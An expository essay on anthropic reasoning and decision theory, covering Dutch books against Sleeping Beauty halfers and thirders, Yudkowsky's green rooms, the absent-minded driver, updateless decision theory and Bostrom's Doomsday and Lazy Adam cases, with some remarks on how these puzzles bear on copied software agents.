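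This pairing does not protect every kind of halfer. Lewis's halfer, who follows the self-sampling assumption (SSA), becomes 2/3 confident of heads on learning that it is Monday. The LessWrong post *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers* gives a Dutch book that exploits this. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that loses $14 on heads and wins $16 on tails. On Monday, after learning the day, she accepts another that wins $11 on heads and loses $19 on tails, so she loses $3 overall either way. EDT does not prevent this loss, because she knows she makes the Monday bet only once.

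EDT is therefore safe for a "double halfer", who keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads even after learning that it is Monday. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) accordingly pairs EDT and CDT with generalized forms of double halfing and thirding, respectively. A double halfer who uses CDT can still face a guaranteed loss, even without a bet on Sunday. Suppose that a bet offered at each waking wins $10 on heads and loses $8 on tails, and that on Monday, once she knows the day, she can also make a bet that loses $11 on heads and wins $15 on tails. She accepts every bet and loses $1 in total whether the coin lands heads or tails.

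### White, black and grey rooms

Briggs assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer drops this assumption and finds that EDT then leads both halfers and thirders to a guaranteed loss.

In this case the researchers always wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and wipe her memory in between. Only the colour of the room varies. A fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. The bookmaker offers an opening bet before the experiment, and a room bet whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room.

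| Monday's room, then Tuesday's (1/4 each) | White, grey | White, black | Black, grey | Black, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second coin | Grey | Opposite | Grey | Opposite |
| Opening bet | +$22 | −$20 | +$22 | −$20 |
| Room bet on Monday | −$24 | +$9 | −$24 | +$9 |
| Room bet on Tuesday | no bet | +$9 | no bet | +$9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

The opening bet is worth $1 on average, so Beauty accepts it. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three of the four sequences contain a white room, each exactly once, so she gives each a credence of 1/3. In two of the three, the second coin landed "opposite". A CDT agent values the room bet at two-thirds of $9 minus one-third of $24, which is −$2, and refuses. An EDT agent reasons that the wall colour is irrelevant to whether to bet, so if she accepts in a white room she would also accept in a black one. She therefore expects to win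 $9 in each room, or $18 in total, if the coin landed "opposite". Two-thirds of $18 minus one-third of $24 is +$4, so she accepts. She reasons the same way in a black room, and she loses $2 overall whichever way the second coin lands.

Her mistake comes from a biased sample of black rooms, which includes those where the bet wins but not the one where it loses. Accepting the bet in a black room loses money only in the sequence black-then-grey, and she has just ruled out that sequence by seeing white walls.

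Conitzer checks that this does not depend on a particular theory of self-location. Thirders give the three sequences equal credence, and so do halfers who discard the sequences that the evidence rules out. Halfers who treat the present waking as a random draw from all the wakings that occur also give them equal credence, because every sequence contains two wakings. One way to avoid the loss is to include only white and black wakings in the reference class, leaving out grey ones. Beauty's credence in "opposite" then falls to 1/2, the room bet is worth −$3, and an EDT agent refuses it. But the only apparent reason to exclude the grey rooms is that the bookmaker offers no bets there, and it would be odd if Beauty's credences depended on which bets were available.

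An EDT agent could also deny that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Tewolde and colleagues define their EDT agent this way, so it treats a change of plan as applying only to situations it cannot tell apart. Conitzer finds this restriction implausible as a general rule, since someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left should expect her to be kind to people on her right too. Even if the link between the rooms is imperfect, an EDT agent facing these stakes accepts as long as accepting in one room raises her probability of accepting in the other by more than a third.

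Conitzer also gives a version with two people and no amnesia, which can be retold with the Dublin and Oslo copies. The copies share one bank account, and both want it to grow. Their operator pauses them, then restarts only Dublin with probability 1/4, only Oslo with probability 1/4, and both with probability 1/2. Each copy can see which city it is in. When the Dublin copy restarts, it uses ordinary conditional probability to calculate a 2/3 chance that Oslo is running too, so halfers and thirders agree. If a bookmaker offers the copies the same bets, splitting the opening bet between them, two EDT copies are certain to lose $2 from the account.

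Conitzer is less sure that this counts as irrational, because rational agents can also do badly as a group in the prisoner's dilemma. But unlike the prisoners, the copies all want the same thing. Tewolde and colleagues give reasons to expect such cases in practice. Many users may run instances of one AI agent that do not share information, and another party may simulate an agent beforehand to check that it is trustworthy.

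### The four pairings compared

The next table gives the value each agent puts on each waking bet. A positive number means the agent accepts the bet and falls for that Dutch book.

| | Hitchcock: heads +11, tails −9 | Briggs: heads −19, tails +6 | Conitzer: grey −24, opposite +9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer with CDT | **+$1.00** | −$6.50 | −$2.00 |
| Thirder with CDT | −$2.33 | −$2.33 | −$2.00 |
| Halfer with EDT | −$3.50 | −$3.50 | **+$4.00** |
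| Thirder with EDT | −$8.33 | **+$1.67** | **+$4.00** |

Only the thirder who uses CDT refuses all three. As *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers* explains, this agent is safe whenever the payoffs from different wakings add up, because its choices then match the best Sunday policy. It can still go wrong when the value of a choice at one waking depends on the choice at another. Suppose that tails pays a prize only if Beauty presses a button at both wakings, and that each press costs a little. If she expects not to press at the other waking, a press now is wasted, so she may settle on never pressing even when always pressing would be better. The post also describes Theodore Korzukhin's 2020 game of this kind, in which a CDT thirder can settle on a losing choice. She can equally settle on refusing, so the loss is not forced on her.

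The thirder's safety also depends on how closely the other decision-makers resemble her. Earlier work showed that when they are exact copies, the ex ante optimal policy is always available to a CDT thirder. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends this result to imperfect copies and predictors whose behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's. If their behaviour can jump in response to a tiny change in the agent's policy, no reasonable theory of self-location always makes the ex ante optimal policy available to a CDT agent.

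### Does a guaranteed loss show that the agent is irrational?

A Dutch book is weak evidence of irrationality if the bookmaker knows more than the agent. Hitchcock made this point with a deliberately unfair book against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty buys a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On Monday, she buys another that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails, which a thirder considers fair. She loses $5 either way. The scheme works only if the bookmaker knows not to offer the second bet again on Tuesday. If the coin landed tails, a bookmaker who took the same amnesia drug as Beauty would sell her the second bet on both days, and she would finish $5 ahead.

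If Beauty knows that the offer comes only on Mondays, she can infer the day from the offer. Her credence in tails then falls to 1/2 and she refuses. The Dutch books in the table above work even if the bookmaker shares her amnesia and explains the whole scheme to her in advance. The distinction between losing money and being irrational matters in practice for software agents, because whoever restarts an agent usually knows which run it is. An operator who hides the rule for making offers can therefore take money from even a flawless reasoner.

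Philosophers also disagree about whether accepting a bet at two wakings is one choice or two. In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) defends halfing by treating it as one choice and blaming CDT for the loss. Zhang argues that CDT suits cases like Newcomb's problem, where the other relevant facts are already in the past, whereas on Monday Beauty has yet to make her Tuesday choice. This is not a convincing reason to set CDT aside, because in CDT only an act's effects matter, and Beauty's amnesia means her Monday choice can't affect her Tuesday choice.

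Zhang also points out that Beauty can decline to take part. Suppose a CDT halfer is sure that she accepts at every other waking. With the stakes in Hitchcock's row of bets, accepting now is worth −$3.50 and refusing is worth −$4.50, so she accepts only to limit her losses. Zhang argues that a rational person who foresaw this would leave the experiment. Leaving would save her money, but needing to protect herself from her own later choices is already a sign that something is wrong with how she makes them. An agent whose operator decides when to restart it may not be able to leave.

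Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, defend the halfer's credence without relying on EDT. They accept that Beauty should bet as if heads had a probability of 1/3, but deny that her credence in heads should be 1/3. They compare her situation to one where someone tosses a fair coin and offers you an even bet on heads. You know that if the coin landed heads, forgers have replaced all the money with worthless copies, and if it landed tails, the money is real. You should refuse the bet because you can lose real money but never win any, yet your credence in heads should stay at 1/2. They think Beauty is in a similar position, because she is offered the Tuesday bet only if the coin landed tails, in which case a bet on heads loses.

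The forgery case shows that fair betting odds can differ from credences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* confirms that such arguments assume a link between the two. It is less clear that the case fits Beauty. Bradley and Leitgeb value her waking bet by adding the Monday bet, which is worth nothing on average, to the Tuesday bet, which can only lose. That sum is the value of accepting on both days, and a CDT agent choosing for one waking has no reason to use it. In a second example, the agent hallucinates an extra bet if the coin lands heads and cannot tell it from a real one. But Beauty, once awake, can rule out being asleep on a Tuesday after heads, and a thirder may say that this is the evidence that moves her from 1/2 to 1/3. Draper and Pust also found the criticism unconvincing, though they had other doubts about Hitchcock's argument.

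*Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) shows that the losses can also arise when Beauty doesn't judge bets by their average payoff. Abramowitz thinks average payoff is the wrong standard for someone who bets repeatedly from the same pot of money. If a coin toss adds 50% to your wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails, you gain 5% per toss on average, but one win and one loss leave you with 90% of what you had. Over many tosses you will almost certainly lose nearly everything. Abramowitz's Beauty instead accepts a bet only if it would make her wealth grow in the long run.

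A halfer of this kind is still exploitable if she judges each bet separately. Suppose she starts with $100, and a Sunday bet removes 35% of her wealth on heads and doubles it on tails. Each waking bet adds 50% on heads and removes 32% on tails. Each bet passes her test because the product of its two multipliers is above 1 (0.65 × 2 = 1.3 and 1.5 × 0.68 = 1.02). She finishes with $97.50 after heads and $92.48 after tails. A thirder refuses the waking bet because she gives the tails multiplier double weight, and 1.5 × 0.68 × 0.68 is only about 0.69.

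Abramowitz proves that no Dutch book of this kind works against the thirder. If every bet passes the thirder's test, the product of her final wealth after heads and after tails must exceed the square of her starting wealth, so she cannot lose in both cases. But a halfer who uses EDT would also count the tails multiplier twice and refuse the same bet, so the proof does not settle which credence is right. *Sleeping Beauty and Markov Chains* (Tarłowski, 2025) argues that long-run frequencies do not settle it either. Over many repetitions, a third of wakings follow heads, but the wakings are not independent trials, since a Tuesday waking can only come after a Monday waking with tails.

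Whether the losses count against the credence or the decision rule therefore depends on which one a person already accepts. Someone committed to CDT has a good reason to be a thirder. Zhang thinks EDT fits the problem better and so concludes that 1/2 is correct. But Zhang's argument does not address Conitzer's Dutch book, and an EDT halfer who uses Zhang's own figures is vulnerable to it. In a variation on Sleeping Beauty by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, a friend shows Beauty red or blue paper when she wakes. A die roll decides which colour she sees on Monday, and if she wakes on Tuesday she sees the other one. Zhang agrees that on seeing red, Beauty should have a credence of 1/3 in heads, even though the colour has nothing to do with the coin.

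Conitzer's stakes work here unchanged, with heads in place of grey and tails in place of "opposite". Without the coloured paper, an EDT halfer values the waking bet at half of $18 minus half of $24, or −$3, and refuses. After seeing either colour, she values it at +$4, provided she thinks she would choose the same way with the other colour, so she accepts and loses $2 for certain. This sensitivity to an irrelevant detail is a serious weakness in a rule for software agents, because two runs of the same agent will rarely receive exactly the same input, and a different timestamp could have the same effect as the coloured paper.

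A UDT agent avoids all of these losses, whether halfers or thirders are right. It chooses its policy on Sunday, and refusing every bet loses nothing, so it never chooses a policy that guarantees a loss. In the coloured-rooms case, it takes the opening bet, worth $1, and plans to refuse the room bets, worth −$3 together. It avoids the loss only if it keeps to that plan when it wakes in a white room and the odds appear to have changed.

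## When an agent abandons its own best plan after learning where it is

A Dutch book takes a bookmaker and a carefully chosen series of bets. But an agent can also defeat itself over a single offer, if learning where it is leads it to drop a good plan. Yudkowsky's 2009 puzzle about copies who abandon their joint plan is the standard example. LessWrong readers picked it apart in a thread headed *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*

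### Green rooms and red rooms

An experimenter makes 20 copies of an agent and wakes each one in its own room. As a coin flip, he uses a binary digit of pi that the agent has never looked up. On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red. On tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. The experimenter then asks every copy in a green room whether he should give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He does so only if they all say yes. The copies care about one another, so each wants the highest total for the group.

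| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in green rooms | 18 gain $1 | 2 gain $1 |
| Copies in red rooms | 2 lose $3 | 18 lose $3 |
| Total for the group | +$12 | −$52 |

Before the experiment, saying yes has an expected value of half of $12 minus half of $52, or −$20, so the agent wants its copies to say no. When it wakes and sees green walls, its credence in heads rises to 90%, because 18 of the 20 copies are in green rooms after heads and only 2 after tails. SSA and SIA both give this figure, since 20 copies exist either way. Saying yes now seems to have an expected value of 90% of $12 minus 10% of $52, or +$5.60. Every copy in a green room makes the same calculation and says yes, and the group loses $20 on average. The agent makes this switch even though it knew beforehand that some copies would see green and what those copies would conclude.

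The conflict remains even if the agent cares only about paperclips, and saying yes creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. Saying yes is then worth −1 paperclip in advance and +0.6 after seeing green. This counts against Yudkowsky's first suspicion, which was that the copies were counting their green-room companions twice, once in the probability and once in the winnings.

The problem also arises without copies. A commenter called Psy-Kosh replaced them with 20 ordinary people who can agree on a strategy in advance. Each draws a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red marbles or the reverse, and everyone with a green marble votes on the same offer. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good point, and agreed that anyone holding a green marble should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green. So the inference from the marble is sound, and the problem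 must come from how the voters use it.

In a variant, the experimenter picks one of the 20 people at random and acts on that person's answer only if they hold a green marble. Before anyone draws, the expected value of saying yes is now +$2.80, because a mostly green bucket is nine times as likely as a mostly red one to lead to a decision. The plan is to say yes, and whoever draws green still wants to say yes. In the original version, a group of green-holders makes the decision no matter which bucket the experimenter used, so the decision is no more likely in the good case than in the bad one, even though seeing green tells a person a lot about the bucket.

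Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should take only its share of the responsibility. In the paperclip version, a copy would be 1/18 responsible for the gain on heads and 1/2 responsible for the loss on tails. Saying yes then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips, so the copy refuses. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww", but the arithmetic works because dividing by the number of voters cancels the extra weight that their number gave to heads.

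### The absent-minded driver

Economists had found a similar conflict in a problem with one person and no coin. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man planning his drive home from a bar. If he leaves the highway at the first exit, he reaches a disastrous area (payoff 0). The second exit takes him home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look identical, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has passed another.

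If the driver has to make the same choice at every exit, he should plan to continue and end up at the motel. But when he reaches an exit while following that plan, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth 2. If he would leave at any exit, however, he must be at the first one, where leaving is worth nothing. That sends him back to the plan to continue, which makes leaving seem to be worth 2 again.

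He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². This is highest when p is 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

Suppose he adopts that plan and reaches an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so a thirder's credence that this is the first is 3/5. He now considers continuing with a new probability q, both here and at any later exit. His expected payoff is 4q − 3q² if this is the first exit and 4 − 3q if it is the second. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 gives 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q², which is highest when q is 1/3. Switching to 1/3 seems to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both exits averages only 1, which is no better than always going to the motel.

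His mistake is to assume that he kept to 2/3 at any earlier exit. If he accepts this reasoning now, he would have accepted it there too. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) therefore deny that there is a paradox, arguing that the driver controls only what he does at the present exit and should take his behaviour at the other one as given. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving now is worth 2/5 of 4, or 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, which also comes to 1.6. Since the two options are worth the same, he has no reason to change his plan.

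This defence depends on the thirder's credence. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rival view, corresponding to halfing, on which the driver is 2/3 confident that he is at the first exit. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he would want to continue every time. As with the Dutch books, CDT agrees with the advance plan only when combined with thirding.

Thirding also makes the driver value his journey at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 when he reaches an exit, which is odd because he was certain to reach one. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) accepts that his valuation changes but denies that this gives him a reason to break his plan. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, shows how a valuation can change harmlessly. A passenger has a 1/2 chance of leaving the road at the first junction, a 1/4 chance of leaving at the second, and a 1/4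 chance of reaching the end. A $30 ticket pays $100 if he reaches the end. He should refuse it at the start, where it loses $5 on average. But if he gets the same offer at every junction and cannot tell the junctions apart, buying each time gains $5 on average, because the ticket offered at the second junction is worth more than $30. He can decide at the start to refuse the ticket there and buy at every junction, and he will have no reason to change that plan later.

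### What the driver controls

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to Aumann and others, Piccione and Rubinstein see no compelling reason why the driver must treat his other choice as fixed. He knows he will face exactly the same situation again, so changing his mind now is surely some evidence about what he will do later. They find it plausible either to treat the other choice as fixed or to treat the change of mind as evidence about it, but they think neither way of reasoning is valid in every case.

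They also describe a version that suits software. The driver follows a program, and at each exit he can either run it or replace it with another that will control every exit from then on. This driver does control his later choice. The calculation that gave 1/3 is correct for him if he kept to 2/3 at any earlier exit, but he would have had the same chance to replace the program there. The only program he would never want to replace leaves the road at each exit with probability 5/9.

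| How the driver chooses at an exit | Chance of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the advance plan | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Uses EDT with a thirder's credence | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Uses the only program he would never replace | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Re-optimises as if he had kept to the plan until now | 1/3 | 1.00 |

The second row comes from a reader's calculation on LessWrong, which mistakenly double-counts every journey that reaches the second exit, although each journey has only one payoff. The third row is more troubling for anyone building agents, because the driver does worse when he can revise his program than when he can't.

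### Choosing without asking where one is

UDT removes the conflict by never using the probability of being at the first exit. In a 2009 LessWrong post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai writes the journey as a short program that calls the driver's decision rule at both exits. The UDT agent picks the rule with the best average result, which is to continue with probability 2/3. In the green rooms, the same method gives the answer no, whatever colour the agent sees. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* treats the driver's case as a relative of Newcomb's problem in which the two choices match because of his poor memory, so no predictor is needed.

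Yudkowsky thought that an agent facing the green rooms would rewrite itself to stop updating on its location. But this worried him because some cosmological theories predict huge numbers of Boltzmann brains, which are momentary minds that form by chance with false memories. An agent that never treats its own experience as evidence seems unable to deny that it is probably one of them. A commenter replied that a UDT agent doesn't need to decide whether it is one, because it chooses for every mind that shares its reasoning, and nearly all the good it can do comes through those that last long enough to act.

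Armstrong reaches similar results for copies with anthropic decision theory, which he describes as the anthropic version of UDT. It uses only the probabilities an outsider would give, the agent's goals, and the links between the copies' decisions. The agent looks for links that come true if everyone believes them. For example, two identical copies will choose alike if they believe they will, but believing they will choose differently would not make it true. The agent accepts a link that passes this test with any other agent that would also accept it, then maximises its expected utility.

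This makes the copies' attitudes to one another matter as much as the odds. Suppose that heads creates one copy, who is equally likely to be Beauty or Snow White, and tails creates both. Someone offers each copy a ticket that pays $1 on tails. Copies who want the highest total will pay up to 67 cents, as before. Selfish copies may or may not agree with them, because Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness:

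- A "physically" selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty. At price x, she loses x in the quarter of cases where heads creates her, and gains 1 − x in the half where the coin lands tails. She breaks even at 67 cents.
- A "psychologically" selfish Beauty identifies with whichever copy heads creates. She loses x in half of all cases and gains 1 − x in the other half, so she breaks even at 50 cents.

An agent that cares about average welfare also starts at 50 cents, but its price rises towards 67 cents as the number of other people it cares about grows. Armstrong compares this to how SSA's answers shift with the reference class. In both cases, people who have nothing to do with the coin affect the result.

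Armstrong's argument is less secure for selfish copies. He assumes that agents should choose alike whenever their linked choices lead to the same payoffs, and recognises that a causal decision theorist could object. His theory also does not settle how agents with different goals should divide the gains from cooperating. In the green rooms, a selfish copy has a simple reason to say yes, since it is certain to receive $1. An agent that wants its copies to keep to the plan must therefore ensure that they still care about one another.

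### Keeping CDT and changing the beliefs

Another approach keeps CDT but changes what the agent believes about where it is. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that thinks it may be the predictor's simulation takes one box. Cooper and colleagues ask how widely this idea applies.

The first case has a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. She tosses a coin. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A halfer's credence in being the simulation is 1/4, and a thirder's is 1/3. If the simulation cares about the real agent's money, both agents take only the opaque box. The halfer values this at $249,250 more than taking both boxes, and the thirder at $332,667 more.

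With a much weaker predictor, the halfer and thirder can choose differently. Judged in advance, taking one box is better whenever the predictor runs the simulation more than 0.1% of the time. At that rate, her predictions are right 50.05% of the time. A CDT thirder switches to one box at exactly that threshold, while a CDT halfer keeps taking both boxes until the simulation runs almost 0.2% of the time.

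A predictor can work without simulating anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with the prediction, because something that always matches its behaviour is in some respects as good as a copy. This is the most doubtful step in the argument. If a predictor used a sample of someone's DNA, it would be strange for that person to wonder whether they were the lab results. The mathematics still works without a simulation, but it is then harder to interpret the agent's credences as beliefs about where it is.

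A CDT thirder may not choose the best advance plan even when that plan is available. When the other decision-makers are exact copies, it can settle on any policy that no slight change would improve, as judged in advance. Suppose every copy in a green room says yes with probability p. The offer is then worth 6p¹⁸ − 26p² dollars in advance. Always saying yes loses $20 on average. If each copy says yes only 99% of the time, the loss grows to about $20.48, because an occasional no breaks the agreement of 18 copies far more often than the agreement of 2. CDT copies that all expect the others to say yes therefore have no reason to say yes slightly less often, although they would lose nothing if they all said no.

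Cooper and colleagues give an example in which the range is even wider. Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, Theodora, who decides twice with amnesia in between. Theodora's choices loosely follow Dorothea's, as if each time she ran three simulations of Dorothea and usually went with the majority. A thirder in Dorothea's position would be 1/7 confident that she is Dorothea and 6/7 confident that she is one of the six simulations. She can settle on always defecting, on cooperating with probability 0.88, which is the best policy she could have, or on cooperating with probability 0.36, which is the worst.

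An agent could avoid bad policies by working out the best plan directly, but this quickly becomes impractical. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 61 problems of this general kind in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*. In some of them, developers test an AI agent in simulations that it cannot tell from real use or remember afterwards. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer when it finishes failed on all but tiny problems.

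They therefore looked for policies that a CDT agent would have no reason to abandon, though such policies can be poor. Suppose the driver faces three exits, with a payoff of 10 for taking the third, 1 for passing them all and 0 otherwise. If his policy is always to exit, he gets nothing, and continuing once wouldn't help because he would then take the second exit. Continuing with a probability of about 74% at each exit would get him 1.83 on average. In the experiments, regret matching methods usually found stable policies much faster than standard gradient methods did, and often found more valuable ones. So a forgetful agent's final policy may depend on how it searched as well as on its decision theory.

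### The costs of never updating

An agent that always keeps to its advance plan will sometimes give up money and get nothing in return, as in counterfactual mugging. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and she asks for the $100. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so a UDT agent pays. CDT and EDT agents refuse, because paying now neither causes a reward nor provides evidence of one.

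Whether the UDT agent is making a mistake depends on whether it should care about an outcome it knows did not happen. *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* applies an updateless rule to this problem, but concedes in the discussion that the argument still has to address the possibility that updating can be described as a matter of values. An agent that cares only about the course of events it finds itself in will act like one that updates. If caring only about that is reasonable, refusing to pay doesn't show that the agent is bad at pursuing its goals.

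Yudkowsky's use of a digit of pi makes the sacrifice stranger. If the coin were a quantum event, and every possible outcome happened in some branch of reality, copies who turned down the offer would be protecting others who really exist. But a digit of pi could not have been different, so if the digit corresponds to heads, the copies give up $12 to spare a group that could never have existed.

A UDT agent can still learn from what it observes. It can plan to carry an umbrella if it sees rain, and then look out of the window. It differs from an ordinary learner only where the outcome in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another. In those cases, how well it does depends on its prior. With the stakes above, a UDT agent pays the $100 even if its prior gives tails a probability of only 1%. If the true chance was one in a million and the 1% was its builders' error, the agent will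 still pay, even after seeing overwhelming evidence of the error. A UDT agent may therefore be stuck with a bad prior that an agent that updates could correct.

Bad priors are also dangerous when several updateless agents meet. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing. If one visibly commits to demanding $8, the other does best to accept $2. Each therefore wants to commit first, before it has learned much about its opponent, but if both demand $8, they get nothing. An updateless agent is vulnerable to this race because it can treat its policy as settled from the start. If it starts out believing that most opponents give way, it may keep demanding $8 from an opponent that clearly won't.

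The agent could instead plan to back down when it meets a stubborn opponent, but opponents who know this have a reason to be stubborn. Whether flexibility benefits the agent depends on which opponents it expects to meet, so agents with different priors will choose different policies. They may also disagree about what a fair division is. Greater intelligence would not necessarily make their priors converge.

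### The case for updating anyway

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) argues that an agent can use EDT and still treat its location as evidence. An agent that does both overpays for Beauty's ticket and says yes in the green rooms. DiGiovanni's defence is that the right act depends on which choices the agent has. If it can bind itself before the experiment, under EDT it should commit to the best plan, and the tempting act is then no longer an option. If it had no such chance, it should act on what it now believes. Likewise, in counterfactual mugging, an agent that can commit beforehand should agree to pay, and one that simply finds itself facing the request should refuse.

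Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has objected that such an agent counts its evidence twice. His example is a calculator that gives the right answer 99% of the time. Suppose 100 copies of an agent each use such a calculator to check a mathematical claim that they initially consider 50% likely to be true. Each copy whose calculator shows "true" may place a bet that wins $1 if the claim is true and loses $999 if it is false, and the copies share the proceeds. If the claim is true, about 99 copies bet and win $99 in total. If it is false, about one copy bets and loses $999. Evaluated in advance, the policy of betting loses $450 on average. But a copy that sees "true" becomes 99% confident in the claim, and if it also assumes that it is choosing for every copy that sees the same thing, it values the bet at 99% of $99 minus 1% of $999, or about $88.

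DiGiovanni sees no error in this. The evidence favours the world where the claim is true, and that world also contains more copies whose choices match the agent's own, so the agent should count both facts. Anyone who objects that the policy loses money on average is judging the agent from a position it is no longer in.

He also objects to choosing beliefs for their betting results. The Dutch books suggest that an EDT agent should be a halfer and a CDT agent a thirder. Someone unsure which decision theory is right would then have to adjust their credence in a coin toss to match their confidence in EDT, and adjust it again if they became more selfish. DiGiovanni finds this bizarre, because what the world is like does not depend on how one ought to act. This is a good objection to using bets to settle what Beauty should believe. It is a weaker argument for acting on those beliefs as EDT recommends,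 since a UDT agent can hold any credences and still keep to its plan.

The defence also relies on the agent having had a chance to commit. A person who hears about the green rooms in advance can make a promise or sign a contract. But an operator can start 20 copies of an AI agent already in their rooms, so that none of them has had a chance to commit. By DiGiovanni's standard, the copies that see green walls and say yes have made no mistake, but an operator who has to cover their losses will still lose $20 on average.

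## Agents that expect to change the odds by making copies

In the puzzles so far, someone else decides how many copies of an agent wake up. An agent that can create or delete copies of itself may wrongly conclude that it can make a chance event more likely. This can happen if its beliefs about the event depend on how many observers exist, and it makes the number of observers depend on the event. The agent will then put effort into a plan that has no effect on the event, and may have to create a huge number of copies when the plan fails.

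### From the Doomsday argument to Lazy Adam

The simplest reasoning of this kind is the Doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived in the early 1980s. In *The Doomsday argument*, Bostrom (1997) urged the Extropians to discuss it again because it might refute the core of their hopes for the future.

*The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) gives a numerical example. About 60 billion people were born before you. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that after considering wars and asteroids you give the smaller total a 5% probability. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, you should reason as if you were a random person from everyone who will ever live. Your place in the birth order is then a thousand times more likely if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion, which raises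 the probability of the smaller total from 5% to 98%.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2024) describes a case that makes this look stranger. People have built a device that depends on a digit of a physical constant that nobody has been able to measure. The device will destroy humanity if the digit is even and ensure its survival for millions of years if the digit is odd. The same reasoning implies that the digit is almost certainly even.

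Bostrom, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, uses the argument to construct a method of hunting. Adam and Eve, the only people in the world, have a foolproof way of producing a child and know that doing so would give them billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Suppose the chance of such a deer is one in a million, and that a child would lead to two billion descendants.

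| | Probability before the update | Chance of being one of the first two people | Adam's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deer comes, and there are no descendants | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| No deer comes, and there are two billion descendants | 999,999 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.1% |

Multiplying the first two numbers in each row gives about one in a million for the deer and one in a billion for no deer, so Adam should consider the deer a thousand times likelier and can stay in bed and wait for it. The method even seems to work on past events. If Adam shuffled a deck earlier that morning, the couple can resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top, and then be almost sure that it is.

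Adam can repeat the trick, but each time he has to plan for many more descendants. With Bostrom's figure of a one in 10,000 chance that a deer appears, ten successful mornings in a row would require a plan to create about 10⁴⁰ descendants.

A software agent could try this much more easily, because it can copy itself. Suppose an agent has one guess at a six-digit code and resolves to start a billion copies of itself if the guess is wrong. If its reference class includes only itself and those copies, SSA makes it 99.9% confident that it will guess correctly. It would actually be right about once in a million attempts, and each wrong guess would commit it to running a billion copies.

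### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom also describes a version that people might one day be able to carry out. In 2100, an all-powerful and very stable world government, UN++, learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts may damage human settlements. Astronomers give each burst a 90% chance. The government resolves that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever live by a set factor. If there is only one possible burst and the factor is 1,000, SSA lowers the probability of the burst from 90% to about 0.9%.

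Bostrom argues that neither Adam nor the government gains any real power. Adam's belief is reasonable if SSA is correct, but it is almost certainly false. Someone outside the reference class who knew all the same facts about the world would still put the chance of a deer at one in a million. To work out what would have happened if Adam had tried, Bostrom uses David Lewis's method and considers the possible world most like ours in which Adam tries. That world has our laws of nature and the same history up to that morning, so the deer are wherever they would have been anyway. Adam can follow this reasoning but can't use it, because it relies on knowing that many people were born after him. Like a falling barometer before rain, his resolution is a sign of what will happen, not a cause of it.

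The same holds for UN++. People may be able to set up such a government, and doing so would give them evidence that the bursts won't happen, but it would not give them control over the bursts. SSA also implies that they will almost certainly never carry out the plan. If they did, either a string of remarkable coincidences would follow, or they would be among the very first of an astronomical number of people.

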